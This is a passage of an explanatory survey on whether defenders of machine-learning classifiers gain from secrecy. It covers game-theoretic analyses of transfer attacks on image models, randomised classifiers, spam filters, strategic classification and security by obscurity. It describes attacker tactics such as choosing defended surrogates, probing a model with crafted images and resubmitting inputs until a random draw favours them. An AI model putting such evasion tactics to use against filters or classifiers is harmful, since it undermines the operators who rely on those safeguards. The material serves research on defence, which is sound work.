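| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

On average, attacks work better when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. The benefit is very large against undefended targets and modest against defended ones. On ImageNet, however, the two weakest attacks did slightly better against defended targets with an undefended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended surrogates from across the CIFAR-10 ranking and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks prepared on it transferred, though ten models is a small sample.

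An attacker would therefore like to know whether the target is defended. To measure how much that knowledge helps, Fenaux and colleagues set up a zero-sum game for each attack on each dataset. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. They solved each game twice, once with both sides choosing at the same time and once with the attacker seeing the defender's choice first. Seeing the defender's choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 attack-dataset pairs, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven.

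### Publishing the probabilities and hiding the draw

One of the 11 is an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, which has these payoffs for the attacker:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability $q$. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=30.01+28.15q$$

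with an undefended surrogate and

$$34.84q+36.41(1-q)=36.41-1.57q$$

with a defended one. The attacker will take whichever is larger. The first rises with $q$ and the second falls, so the defender does best where they are equal, at $q=6.40/29.72$, or 21.53%. Both expressions then come to 36.07, which is the value of the game. (The attacker's side works the same way. Using an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time guarantees the attacker 36.07 whatever the defender does.)

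If the defender discloses that it has fixed on an undefended model, the attacker picks an undefended surrogate and gets 58.16. If it discloses a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. The defender therefore prefers the defended model, and disclosure leaves it 0.34 points worse off.

But the transparent defender in this comparison can commit only to a fixed choice, as Fenaux and colleagues state. They compare a defender who hides everything with one who reveals everything, and leave out a defender who publishes the 21.53% and hides only which model is in use. By the minimax theorem, that defender does exactly as well as the one who hides everything. In the two expressions above, the attacker gets 36.07 from either surrogate at 21.53%, so reading the announcement doesn't help.

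The 0.34 points therefore measure the value of hiding the draw, and hiding the policy adds nothing. A new draw for every image works like a replaceable key, and Carlini and colleagues gave this kind of secret as an acceptable example. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for an attacker who knows everything except the draw.

#### How much the hidden draw is worth

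Even the gain from hiding the draw is small and uncertain. Fenaux and colleagues report no error bars. With the 5,000 ImageNet pictures they used, the sampling error for one model's error rate is about 0.7 points. Averaging over many models and testing them all on the same pictures reduces the noise, but by an unknown amount. The gap also depends on the surrogate. It is 0.34 with the defended surrogate of middling robustness, 0.41 with the most robust one and 0.53 with the least robust one.

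The gap also depends on how one counts errors. The payoffs include mistakes on unaltered pictures, where undefended ImageNet models have an error rate about four points lower. If one counts only the errors that VNI-FGSM adds, a defended model is the better choice against either surrogate (1.67 points versus 33.94, and 8.07 versus 10.62). The defender then has no reason to mix, and disclosure does no harm. Across all 18 pairs, counting this way reduces the number in which disclosure hurts the defender from 11 to four. Including all errors is reasonable, because a provider wants correct answers whatever causes the mistakes, but much of the case for mixing then depends on the undefended models' better accuracy on unaltered pictures.

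A realistic attacker would also choose which attack to use. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10. The attacker gained far more, 4.22 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10, from using defended surrogates, which earlier benchmarks had not considered. An attacker can make that improvement without disclosure, since most sensible defenders will defend their models. At equilibrium, the attacker uses a defended surrogate about 96% of the time on ImageNet and always on CIFAR-10.

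Secrecy helps more against attackers who haven't worked this out. Someone who runs VNI-FGSM against a defended ImageNet model gets 30.01 with an undefended surrogate and 36.41 with a defended one. If a public statement would prompt that person to switch, staying silent keeps the attacker's score 6.4 points lower, which is many times the figure from the game. This advantage lasts only until the attacker corrects the mistake.

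#### If the draw leaks

Randomising is risky because the draw can leak. If the defender mixes as above and the attacker learns the result of each draw, the attacker gets 58.16 the 21.53% of the time that the model is undefended and 36.41 the rest of the time, for an average of 41.09. That is worse for the defender than announcing a defended model and sticking to it. Mixing is better for the defender only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%.

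A provider that chooses a model at random once and then runs it for months would probably exceed that. The attacker could submit fifty images prepared on an undefended surrogate and count the mistakes. An average undefended model would get about 29 wrong and an average defended one about 15, so this would usually be enough to tell them apart. The calculation of 36.07 is based on an attacker who does not probe the model this way.

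Making a new random draw for each submission fixes this problem, but it lets an attacker resubmit the same image until it gets a favourable draw. If an image fools only one of two models and the defender picks each model half the time, the image has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first try and a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. The defender can prevent simple resubmission by determining the draw from the image and a secret key, though a slightly different image would still get a new draw. Researchers have tested related randomised transformations.

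#### Random draws among trained sets

The same reasoning applies to the company that faces 20 families of manipulation with a filter that covers 15. Suppose it knows all 20 but can't cover more than 15 in one filter without blocking too much legitimate mail. It could train four filters, each omitting a different five, and pick one at random for each message. Three of the four filters would then cover any given family. A spammer who has read all four lists would get 25% of messages through, whichever family they use.

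A single secret list gives the same 25% on the first message, but once the spammer finds a gap, every message that uses it arrives. With the random draw, the rate stays at 25%.

Randomising doesn't help if the company left out five families because its engineers had never heard of them. All four filters would miss those families, so a spammer who used any of the five would get through on every draw. Randomising can protect a defender who has to choose between known weaknesses, but it can't hide a weakness that every option shares. In that case, the company would do better to use one filter that covers everything it knows about.

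### Why a filter's cut-off should be random

In image classification, the case for mixing depends on the figures. For detecting spam and fraud, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, concluded that the defender must randomise. Their defender doesn't know whether a message comes from an attacker or an ordinary user, and pays a price for blocking ordinary users. The attacker gets a reward $R(v)$ for sending message $v$ and pays a cost $c_d$ if the defender detects it. If the defender flags $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, the attacker expects

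$$R(v)-c_d\,\pi(v)$$

Suppose a spammer gains 1 for each sales word in a message and loses 10 if it is detected. If the company blocks every message with more than five sales words, the spammer uses exactly five. The company then wants to lower its cut-off to four, and the spammer would respond by using four. Eventually the company blocks so much honest mail that it would rather raise the cut-off again, so no fixed cut-off is stable.

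Instead, the company can let through messages with up to three sales words and flag those with four words 10% of the time, those with five 20% of the time, and so on. With four words, the spammer gains 4 but loses an average of 1 to flagging, and with five, the spammer gains 5 but loses an average of 2. The net gain is always 3, so the spammer has no reason to prefer one number of words over another and gains nothing from knowing the percentages. The company applies the policy by drawing a new random cut-off for each message.

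Dritsoula and colleagues proved that, for an optimal policy, the defender generally needs to choose randomly only among filters that apply a cut-off to the attacker's reward. The probability of each cut-off is mostly proportional to how much the reward increases at that point. The attacker imitates the distribution of ordinary messages, but only among the kinds that bring the highest rewards.

This game is not zero-sum, because blocking honest mail hurts the company without benefiting the spammer. But the spammer's choice of message doesn't affect that loss, so adding it to the spammer's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which message is best for the spammer. The minimax theorem then applies to spam filtering even though the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

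Dritsoula and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what each attack is worth to the attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) relaxed this assumption in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. Their defender faces an attacker who could be any of several types with different payoffs, and knows only the probability of each type. The game still has equilibria only in mixed strategies. The defender's equilibrium strategy minimises its loss against the worst reply, so it remains a good choice if the attacker observes it.

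A simple way to implement such a policy is for the defender to compute a detection probability $\pi(v)$ for each message, draw a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, and flag the message if $\pi(v)\ge t$. The function $\pi$ can be public, and only $t$ is secret. However, the model assumes that the defender is uncertain only about what attackers want, and that both players know the full set of possible messages. It therefore doesn't cover a trick that only the spammer has thought of.

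### The dispute over randomised classifiers

Von Neumann's theorem doesn't directly cover image classifiers, because a defender can choose from infinitely many classifiers and an attacker from infinitely many alterations. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a version in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whenever a defender adapts a fixed classifier to the best attack on it, a different attack becomes the best one.

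They also proved that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. To build the mixture, they find the best attack on the first classifier, then choose a second that does as well as possible under that attack. An attack that works on one then tends to fail on the other. The attacker in this proof knows both classifiers and the exact probability of using each.

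Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, extended the minimax theorem to this setting, for an attacker who can move each input by up to a known distance. The lowest error rate a randomised classifier can guarantee against an attacker who knows its probabilities equals the highest error rate an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. So if the defender randomises optimally, the attacker gains nothing from studying the policy.

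A small example in the same paper shows how this works. Half the inputs lie at 0 on a line and have one label. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these have the other label. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Meunier and colleagues consider two classifiers. One gives the second label only to inputs near −1, and the other only to inputs near 1. The attacker can cause an error on every input against either classifier alone. If a coin toss picks the classifier, the attacker has to move each input at 0 left or right without knowing which classifier will receive it. The attack then fails half the time on these inputs, and the overall error rate drops from 100% to 75%.

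This example illustrates the mechanism well but gives little reason to randomise, because a classifier that gave every input the same label would be wrong only half the time, and no attack could increase its error rate.

The experimental evidence is less settled than the theory. Pinot and colleagues (2020) used a conventional adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. They reported that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42% to 55% under an attack adapted to the mixture. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this kind of attack on a mixture can fail to find a successful alteration even when one exists. They designed an attack without that flaw, at least for linear classifiers, and found that mixtures of neural networks were more vulnerable than a single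 adversarially trained network.

This doesn't refute the theorems, which concern the best possible mixture and don't guarantee that a particular training method will find it. But it removes most of the reason to believe in the 13-point gain. It also shows how hard it is to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice to test against adaptive attacks, since Pinot and colleagues had tried to do so.

Meunier and colleagues trained several networks together against attacks on the whole mixture and reported a smaller improvement, just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. With two networks, training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training. They cautioned that the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

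*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the game easier to solve by restricting it to finite lists of defences and white-box attacks. A standard optimisation method can then compute the best probabilities for choosing among the defences. These probabilities are optimal only against the listed attacks, so the defender faces the same difficulty as when choosing a set of manipulations for adversarial training.

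It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on keeping the draw secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that fixing enough random draws in advance can turn a robust randomised classifier into a deterministic one with a closely related loss under attack. Where that works, the defender can keep most of the robustness without needing a secret draw.

### When one side's loss is not the other's gain

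Outside zero-sum games, publishing a policy can be better than hiding it. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player gets a payoff of 1 if both sides choose at the same time, 2 by announcing a fixed choice first, and almost 2.5 by announcing the right probabilities. The announcement changes what the other side wants to do, just as a published rule can change what honest people do. Apart from complications over ties, a player who can publicly commit to the best mixed strategy never does worse than when both sides choose at the same time.

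The attacker has to believe the defender's announced policy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason it might. A defender who guards a set of targets makes a new choice every day, and can build a reputation for choosing with certain probabilities. A mail provider makes such choices constantly, so spammers could learn its probabilities even if it never published them.

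In many games about guarding targets, a defender does not need to know whether attackers are watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that, if there is one attacker with a single resource and a mild condition holds, the best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker does not observe it.

Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, describe a case that seems to favour secrecy even in a zero-sum game. A police station protects three districts and has either one or two patrol units each day, with equal probability. The police lose 12 if either of two districts is attacked while unguarded, and 2 if the third is. On days with two units, the police expect to lose 1.5 if they reveal both. If one unit goes in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell which kind of day it is, and the police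 expect to lose nothing. On days with one unit, they expect to lose 6 either way.

This example is consistent with the minimax theorem, because revealing the number of units reveals the result of a random draw. Suppose the police hide only that number, and publish that one-unit and two-unit days are equally likely and how they deploy on each. They guard each of the two valuable districts half the time on one-unit days and always on two-unit days, which averages 75%. An attacker who knows this expects to gain 3 by attacking either district. When the police hide everything, they lose 6 on half the days and nothing on the rest, which also averages 3, so the benefit again comes from hiding the draw.

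The ranking reverses if catching an attacker in the third district is worth 8 to the police, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. Revealing both units then draws the attacker to that district and gives the police an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 0 from hiding one. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy helps the defender mainly when a game is close to zero-sum.

Defenders can also try to deceive attackers outright. In *Concealment of Intent*, Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025) studied a simplified game about chatbot filters. They proved that an attacker misled about the defender's weak points does no better at equilibrium than one who is not misled, provided the defender's capacity is small relative to the attacker's options.

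The plain-clothes officer works because the number of units really changes from day to day. A company that keeps the same trained set for months is more like a station that always has one unit and hopes people think it sometimes has two.

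## Hidden rules when honest people also adapt: strategic classification

A bank and a creditworthy applicant both gain when the bank approves a loan, so the results on zero-sum games don't settle whether the bank should hide its approval rule. Banks judge applicants partly by things applicants can change, such as how many credit cards they hold. Applicants, good risks or not, will change these things if approval is worth the trouble. Researchers call the study of classifiers that face this behaviour strategic classification.

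*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. Its opening example is a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In the model, a decision-maker publishes a classifier $f$, and a person with true features $x$ can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted. That person makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The reachable set is every $x'$ with $c(x,x')<2$, and the decision-maker knows this set. The decision-maker wants each decision to match the person's true label $h(x)$, which the changes don't affect.

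Because people respond predictably to a published rule, the decision-maker can allow for the response in advance, for instance by raising a cut-off by as much as people can raise their scores. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for cases where the cost of changing features depends on the difference between a value assigned to the new features and one assigned to the old. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard.

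Credit-scoring companies often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. They allowed that further analysis might show that secrecy is necessary in some cases.

### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that designs its rule for applicants who know it, but then hides the rule. Applicants try to infer the rule from other people's results. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's secret score. Applicants then change their features to satisfy their guess $\hat f$.

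Write $\Delta_g(x)$ for the features that person $x$ presents when responding to a rule $g$. The bank's error rate is then

$$\operatorname{err}(f,g)=\Pr\left[\,h(x)\neq f(\Delta_g(x))\,\right]$$

and the price of opacity is its error when the rule is hidden minus its error when the rule is public:

$$\operatorname{err}(f,\hat f)-\operatorname{err}(f,f)$$

A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

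Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, and those with a true score of at least 600 will repay. Anyone can add up to 50 points by rearranging their credit cards, and will do so to get a loan. The bank sets its cut-off at 650. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach 650 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 645. A qualified applicant with a score of 620 raises it only to 645 and doesn't get the loan. Another with 647 sees no need to raise it and doesn't get one either. The bank rejects everyone who started below 650, including all the qualified applicants from 600 up, who make up a quarter of the total. The price of opacity is 25 percentage points, although the guess and the real rule give different results only for scores between 645 and 650, where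 2.5% of applicants started. The error grows because applicants who raise their scores stop at the guessed cut-off, which is in the narrow band where the guess is wrong.

Guessing too high does much less damage than guessing too low. If everyone guesses 655, only the qualified applicants between 600 and 605 give up, and the price of opacity is 2.5 points. A sensible applicant would therefore aim a little above the guess. The main experiments of Ghalme and colleagues leave out this precaution, so they probably overstate the price of opacity for more careful applicants.

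#### When the price must be positive

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether the rule is public. All of them get accepted under a public rule and rejected under a hidden one. The reverse can't happen, because someone who knows the rule gets accepted whenever a change worth making would be enough.

Let $E$ be the enlargement set's share of the population and $E^-$ the share who are in it and unqualified. Hiding the rule adds $E-E^-$ in wrongly rejected people and removes $E^-$ in wrongly accepted ones, so the price is $E-2E^-$. The unqualified members all count as mistakes under the public rule, so $E^-$ is at most $\operatorname{err}(f,f)$. The price must therefore be positive if

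$$E>2\operatorname{err}(f,f)$$

In other words, publishing is better if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public rule's error rate.

Suppose the bank underestimates how far applicants can raise their scores and sets the cut-off at 630. If it publishes the cut-off, unqualified applicants from 580 to 600 can reach it, and the error rate is 10%. If it hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 625, applicants who start below 630 fall short and are rejected. The bank then keeps out the unqualified 10% but also rejects the 15% of applicants who are qualified and score between 600 and 630. The enlargement set is 25% of applicants, more than twice the 10% error rate with a published cut-off, so the condition is met. The error rate rises to 15%, making the price of opacity 5 percentage points.

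### Experiments on synthetic data and loans

In their first experiment, Ghalme and colleagues drew applicants' scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants above 0 were qualified, and any applicant could raise their score by up to 2. Each applicant guessed the rule from a separate sample of past decisions. With only a few examples, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. It fell to about 30 points at around 100 examples and then stayed there, even though the guesses were nearly perfect by about 30 examples. More examples bring a guess closer to the cut-off, but an applicant who aims even slightly too low is still rejected.

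These numbers are high partly because of the setup. The best cut-off is 2, and only about 2% of a normally distributed population starts above it. Nearly everyone in the qualified half therefore has to raise their score by the right amount to be accepted, and few banks would use a rule that almost every good customer had to game.

The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. The classifier used six features that applicants could change, including available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the method of Hardt and colleagues was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered data (84%). When they had to guess it from a few examples, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. By then most applicants were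 changing their features in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

The price of opacity is an average over people who fared very differently. Ghalme and colleagues also followed some users of Prosper's social network who learned only from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One user would have got a loan with an unchanged application. But nearly all of this user's contacts had been refused, so the user guessed the rule wrongly, changed the application to fit that guess and was refused too. When users had few examples to learn from, about half of the creditworthy applicants were refused under the secret rule but would have been approved under a public one.

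The loan results are more realistic than the synthetic ones, but the applicants' responses were simulated. The "correct" answers were Prosper's own credit grades rather than records of who repaid. Real applicants would rarely see 4,096 decisions, though they might get advice from someone who had.

Much of the extra error from hiding the rule arises because the bank can't predict how applicants will respond when they have to guess the rule. Ghalme and colleagues proved that a bank that knew how those guesses depended on its rule could train for them and learn a good classifier again, though they considered such knowledge unrealistic. They measured the extra error by comparing the same classifier when published and when hidden, so their result doesn't show that the best hidden rule is worse than the best public one.

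### Publishing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people start with a probability for each rule that might be in use. The decision-maker can publish any list of rules that includes the real one, and people then eliminate every rule not on the list. For example, an employer might say that interviews will cover lists and binary trees.

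In the paper's first example, two thirds of applicants are type A and qualified, and one third are type B and unqualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff. Passing as type A subtracts 3/4 from a type B applicant's payoff, while passing as type B subtracts 2 from a type A applicant's. Applicants think three rules are equally likely: accept only A, accept only B, or accept nobody. The company actually accepts only A.

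If the company publishes the rule, type B applicants disguise themselves, giving up 3/4 to gain 1. The company then accepts everyone and is right two thirds of the time. No other public rule does better, because accepting only B gets every decision wrong and accepting nobody gets a third right. If the company instead reveals only that it will accept one of the two types, a type B applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance with or without the disguise, and so has no reason to use it. Nobody changes anything, so every decision is right.

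Saying nothing would work just as well here, because a type B applicant would then have a one-in-three chance with or without the disguise. The example therefore shows secrecy beating openness. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, rescaled here, a partial hint beats both. An employer gives a test with a pass mark of 50. Half the applicants are unqualified and would score 0, and half are qualified and would score 40. Each extra point lowers an applicant's utility by 0.01, and passing raises it by 1. Applicants believe that the pass mark is 10 with probability 0.2, 50 with probability 0.1 and 70 with probability 0.7.

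| What the employer reveals | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass mark is 50 | Study up to 50 and pass | Study up to 50 and pass | Half |
| Nothing | Study up to 70 and pass | Study up to 70 and pass | Half |
| The pass mark is 10 or 50 | Study up to 10 and fail | Study up to 50 and pass | All |

After the hint, applicants think a cutoff of 10 is twice as likely as a cutoff of 50. An unqualified applicant can give up 0.1 for a two-thirds chance of acceptance or 0.5 for certainty, and is slightly better off with the first. A qualified applicant already has the two-thirds chance and needs only ten more points to be certain. The hint is true, but it works by giving unqualified applicants false hope. It would probably work only once, because applicants would see from the first round of results that 10 was not enough.

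Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best hint is NP-hard if people's initial beliefs can be anything. In their proof, perfect decisions require people to give the real rule a probability of exactly 2/3 after the hint. People initially give it 1/2, with the other half divided among decoy rules, so the decision-maker has to leave in decoys whose probabilities add up to exactly 1/4. Choosing numbers from a list to hit an exact total is a standard NP-hard problem. If people consider all the rules equally likely, an efficient method can find the best hint.

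Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the decision-maker choose the classifier and the published list of candidate rules together. They assume people are cautious and change their features only if the change guarantees acceptance under every rule on the list. On synthetic data, accuracy was 88.4% with a fully public rule, 94.5% with two candidate rules on the list and 99.2% with three. The extra rules discouraged unqualified people who could satisfy one rule but not all of them.

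On data about employment in Alabama, added vagueness stopped improving accuracy well before the classifier had used all that Hikri and Rosenfeld permitted. When they trained a classifier for full openness and made the published information vague only afterwards, its accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance on their balanced data. This agrees with Ghalme and colleagues' finding that hiding a rule designed to be public can greatly reduce its accuracy, and suggests that a defender who wants secrecy should plan for it during training.

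### When people respond to last year's rule

These models cover a single round, but admissions and lending go on for years, and decision-makers revise their rules as they learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compared revealing the current classifier with revealing only past ones. Universities do something like the second when they publish previous years' cut-off scores. In the model, people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of the old ones. The latest has weight 1, the one before has weight $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$ and so on, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

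Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by two factors. The first is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which measures how long people remember. Suppose a university has long rewarded one of two optional courses, then discovers it should reward the other. If it announces the change, the next qualified applicant takes the right course. If it doesn't, applicants go by a weighted average of past rules, and they keep taking the old course until the new rule outweighs the old one. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a long history, that takes seven rounds, and the university wrongly rejects a qualified applicant in each.

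The second factor is how many different starting points can lead to the same final features. In the usual model of a public rule, people who can't get accepted don't change anything, so a rejected person's features are their true ones. Under a hidden rule, people also make changes that turn out to be useless. If three kinds of applicant all take the same useless course, the university sees three identical applications. When it learns it wrongly rejected one of them, it can't tell which kind of applicant it should have accepted.

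Shao and colleagues found an algorithm whose mistakes grow by at most roughly the product of the two factors. They proved that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but not that both can apply in full at once. Their results assume that some rule in the class would make no mistakes and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise. The second factor comes from people changing their features when they have nothing to gain. Secrecy is one cause of this, but it can also happen under a public rule.

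### When every manipulator is hostile

Strategic classification also applies to attackers, since they usually have a more specific goal than making a classifier fail, such as a spammer who wants people to read an advertisement. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries With Incentives* that adversarial training is too conservative because it prepares for opponents who only want to cause errors. They train against every opponent whose goals fall within a chosen set. If the set includes all possible goals, their method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

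Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of posting the review. A classifier that assumed spammers knew its rule beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the revenue estimates were substantially wrong. This supports designing a filter as though spammers know its rule, but they did not compare publishing the filter with hiding it.

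The case for publishing is weaker against spammers because it depended largely on qualified people who misjudged a hidden rule. In the example with a cut-off of 630, the price of opacity was 5 points because secrecy wrongly excluded 15% of applicants and rightly excluded 10%. Suppose instead that only unqualified applicants alter their scores. Honest applicants between 600 and 630 then fail whether or not the bank publishes the cut-off. The unqualified 10% get in if the bank publishes it, but aim for 625 and fail if it doesn't, so the price of opacity is now −10 points.

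In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections, whatever the classifier. If everyone who manipulates deserves rejection, each such change corrects a mistake, so secrecy can't increase the classifier's error. Even when honest people also manipulate, secrecy doesn't always increase error. Ghalme and colleagues report a synthetic population, a mixture of two normal distributions, for which error under secrecy stayed well below error with a public classifier, however many examples people saw.

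Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for each of the two kinds of mistake separately. In their setting, each person has a single score and the pass mark is at or above the true standard. Publishing the pass mark never turns away more qualified people than any partial release would. However, it lets in at least as many unqualified people as publishing nothing, because anyone who would make the effort to pass while unsure of the mark would also make it when sure. A company that cares mainly about blocking attackers should therefore prefer publishing nothing to publishing the mark, unless no attacker can reach the mark, in which case publishing it lets none in.

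The defender's inability to predict responses also matters less. If a filter is ready for spammers who know its rule, spammers who have to guess can't do better against it. The filter may be stricter than necessary and block some honest mail, but it is no less secure. The long memories in Shao and colleagues' model can even help, because a filter succeeds when it blocks a spammer who is still following last year's rule, whereas a university makes a mistake when it rejects a qualified student who does the same.

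The benefits of vagueness don't extend as easily to attackers. Hikri and Rosenfeld's cautious applicants do nothing unless success is certain, but a spammer will send a message that has a one-in-three chance of getting through. The results of Ghalme and Cohen also assume that each person gets one try. An attacker who can retry will learn from the answers, and a defence designed for attackers who already know the rule may speed up that learning. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, shows that withholding answers near a classifier's boundary works well against attackers who know the boundary but helps those who don't know it to find it.

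Most real filters face both honest and hostile people. A shop that sends a newsletter may reword it to stay out of the spam folder, and if the shop misjudges the filter, customers miss mail they wanted. To avoid this, the shop needs to know what the filter blocks, such as certain phrases or too many links, but not which misspellings and encodings the company trained it on. Likewise, applicants in the bank example need to know the cut-off of 650, but not that the bank chose it by assuming they could add 50 points. The company could explain to honest senders how to stay out of the spam folder and keep its trained set secret, although such advice would help spammers too.

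## Who finds the flaws first: a model of open and closed systems

Outside researchers, like honest senders, could use the company's list of tricks. A researcher who reads it may notice that Base64 is missing and tell the company before a spammer exploits the gap. Many security experts favour openness mainly for this reason. Every system has flaws, and attackers will look for them even if the design is secret, so hiding it may mostly discourage the people who would have reported what they found.

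This claim about how people behave long rested on experience alone. Park and Park (2026) knew of no rigorous analysis, theoretical or empirical, before their paper *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Data are hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it, so Park and Park built a game-theoretic model instead.

### Choosing which system to examine

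The simplest version has two searchers and two systems, one open and one closed but otherwise identical. Each searcher is bad with probability $\beta$ and good otherwise. A good searcher reports a flaw so the owner can fix it, and a bad one exploits or sells it. The two kinds are equally skilled on average, but finding a flaw is worth more to a bad searcher ($V_B$) than to a good one ($V_G$). Park and Park base this difference in value on interviews with researchers, who can earn far more by selling a serious flaw than by reporting it for a bounty or reputation.

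The barrier to examining a system is zero if the system is open and $k$ if it is closed. This barrier can be legal as well as technical, so a company that threatens to sue researchers makes its system more closed.

Each searcher picks one system. A searcher who is alone there finds the flaw first for certain. If both pick the same system, searcher 1 is first with probability

$$\frac{w(s_1)}{w(s_1)+w(s_2)}$$

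where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their skills and $w$ is a weight that increases with skill. Let $p_C$ and $p_O$ be a searcher's chances of being first in the closed and open systems. The closed system is the better choice if

$$V\,(p_C-p_O)\ \ge\ k$$

The closed system's only attraction is weaker competition. A bad searcher will spend $k$ to raise the chance of being first by $k/V_B$, while a good one needs an increase of at least $k/V_G$, which is larger. So at any level of skill, bad searchers are more willing than good ones to examine the closed system. Park and Park prove that if $V_B\ge 2k$ and somebody finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be bad in the closed system than in the open one.

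The words "if somebody does find a flaw" matter a great deal. Suppose that a fifth of searchers are bad, everyone has the same skill, and a flaw is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 3 to a good one. (These numbers are invented.) If both searchers follow the same strategy, the model gives these results:

| Cost of examining the closed system | Closed: bad searcher first | Closed: good searcher first | Closed: nobody looks | Open: bad searcher first |
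|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 11% |
| 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 18% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

At a search cost of 2, the bad searchers all go to the closed system and the good ones all go to the open one, which is very bad for the owner who chose secrecy. At 4.8, anyone who finds a flaw in the closed system is still bad, as the theorem predicts, but hardly anyone looks, so an owner who only wants to avoid attacks would prefer a closed system. At 6, the condition $V_B\ge 2k$ fails and nobody searches the closed system.

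### What changes with many searchers

Park and Park's main theorem allows for any number of open and closed systems and a large and uncertain number of searchers, who differ in motivation. A searcher's reward is now the value of the system multiplied by the searcher's motivation $z$, which tends to be higher for bad searchers but varies within both groups.

As more searchers crowd the open systems, each searcher's chance of being the first to find a flaw there shrinks towards zero. The most motivated then find it worth the effort to examine a closed system. Once an average of five people are examining a system, the chance that nobody is doing so is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. The owner in the last two rows of the table was safe because nobody looked, and would lose that protection if there were enough searchers.

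With enough searchers, a good one is more likely to be first in any open system than in any closed system, and a bad one is more likely to be first in any closed system than in any open system. Apart from the cost of examining closed systems, the theorem needs three conditions:

- Bad searchers tend to be more motivated, and this must hold at the top of the range too. Above some level of motivation, the density of good searchers can be at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the density of bad ones.
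- The expected number of searchers has to exceed some threshold.
- Open systems must be free to examine, at least for some good searchers.

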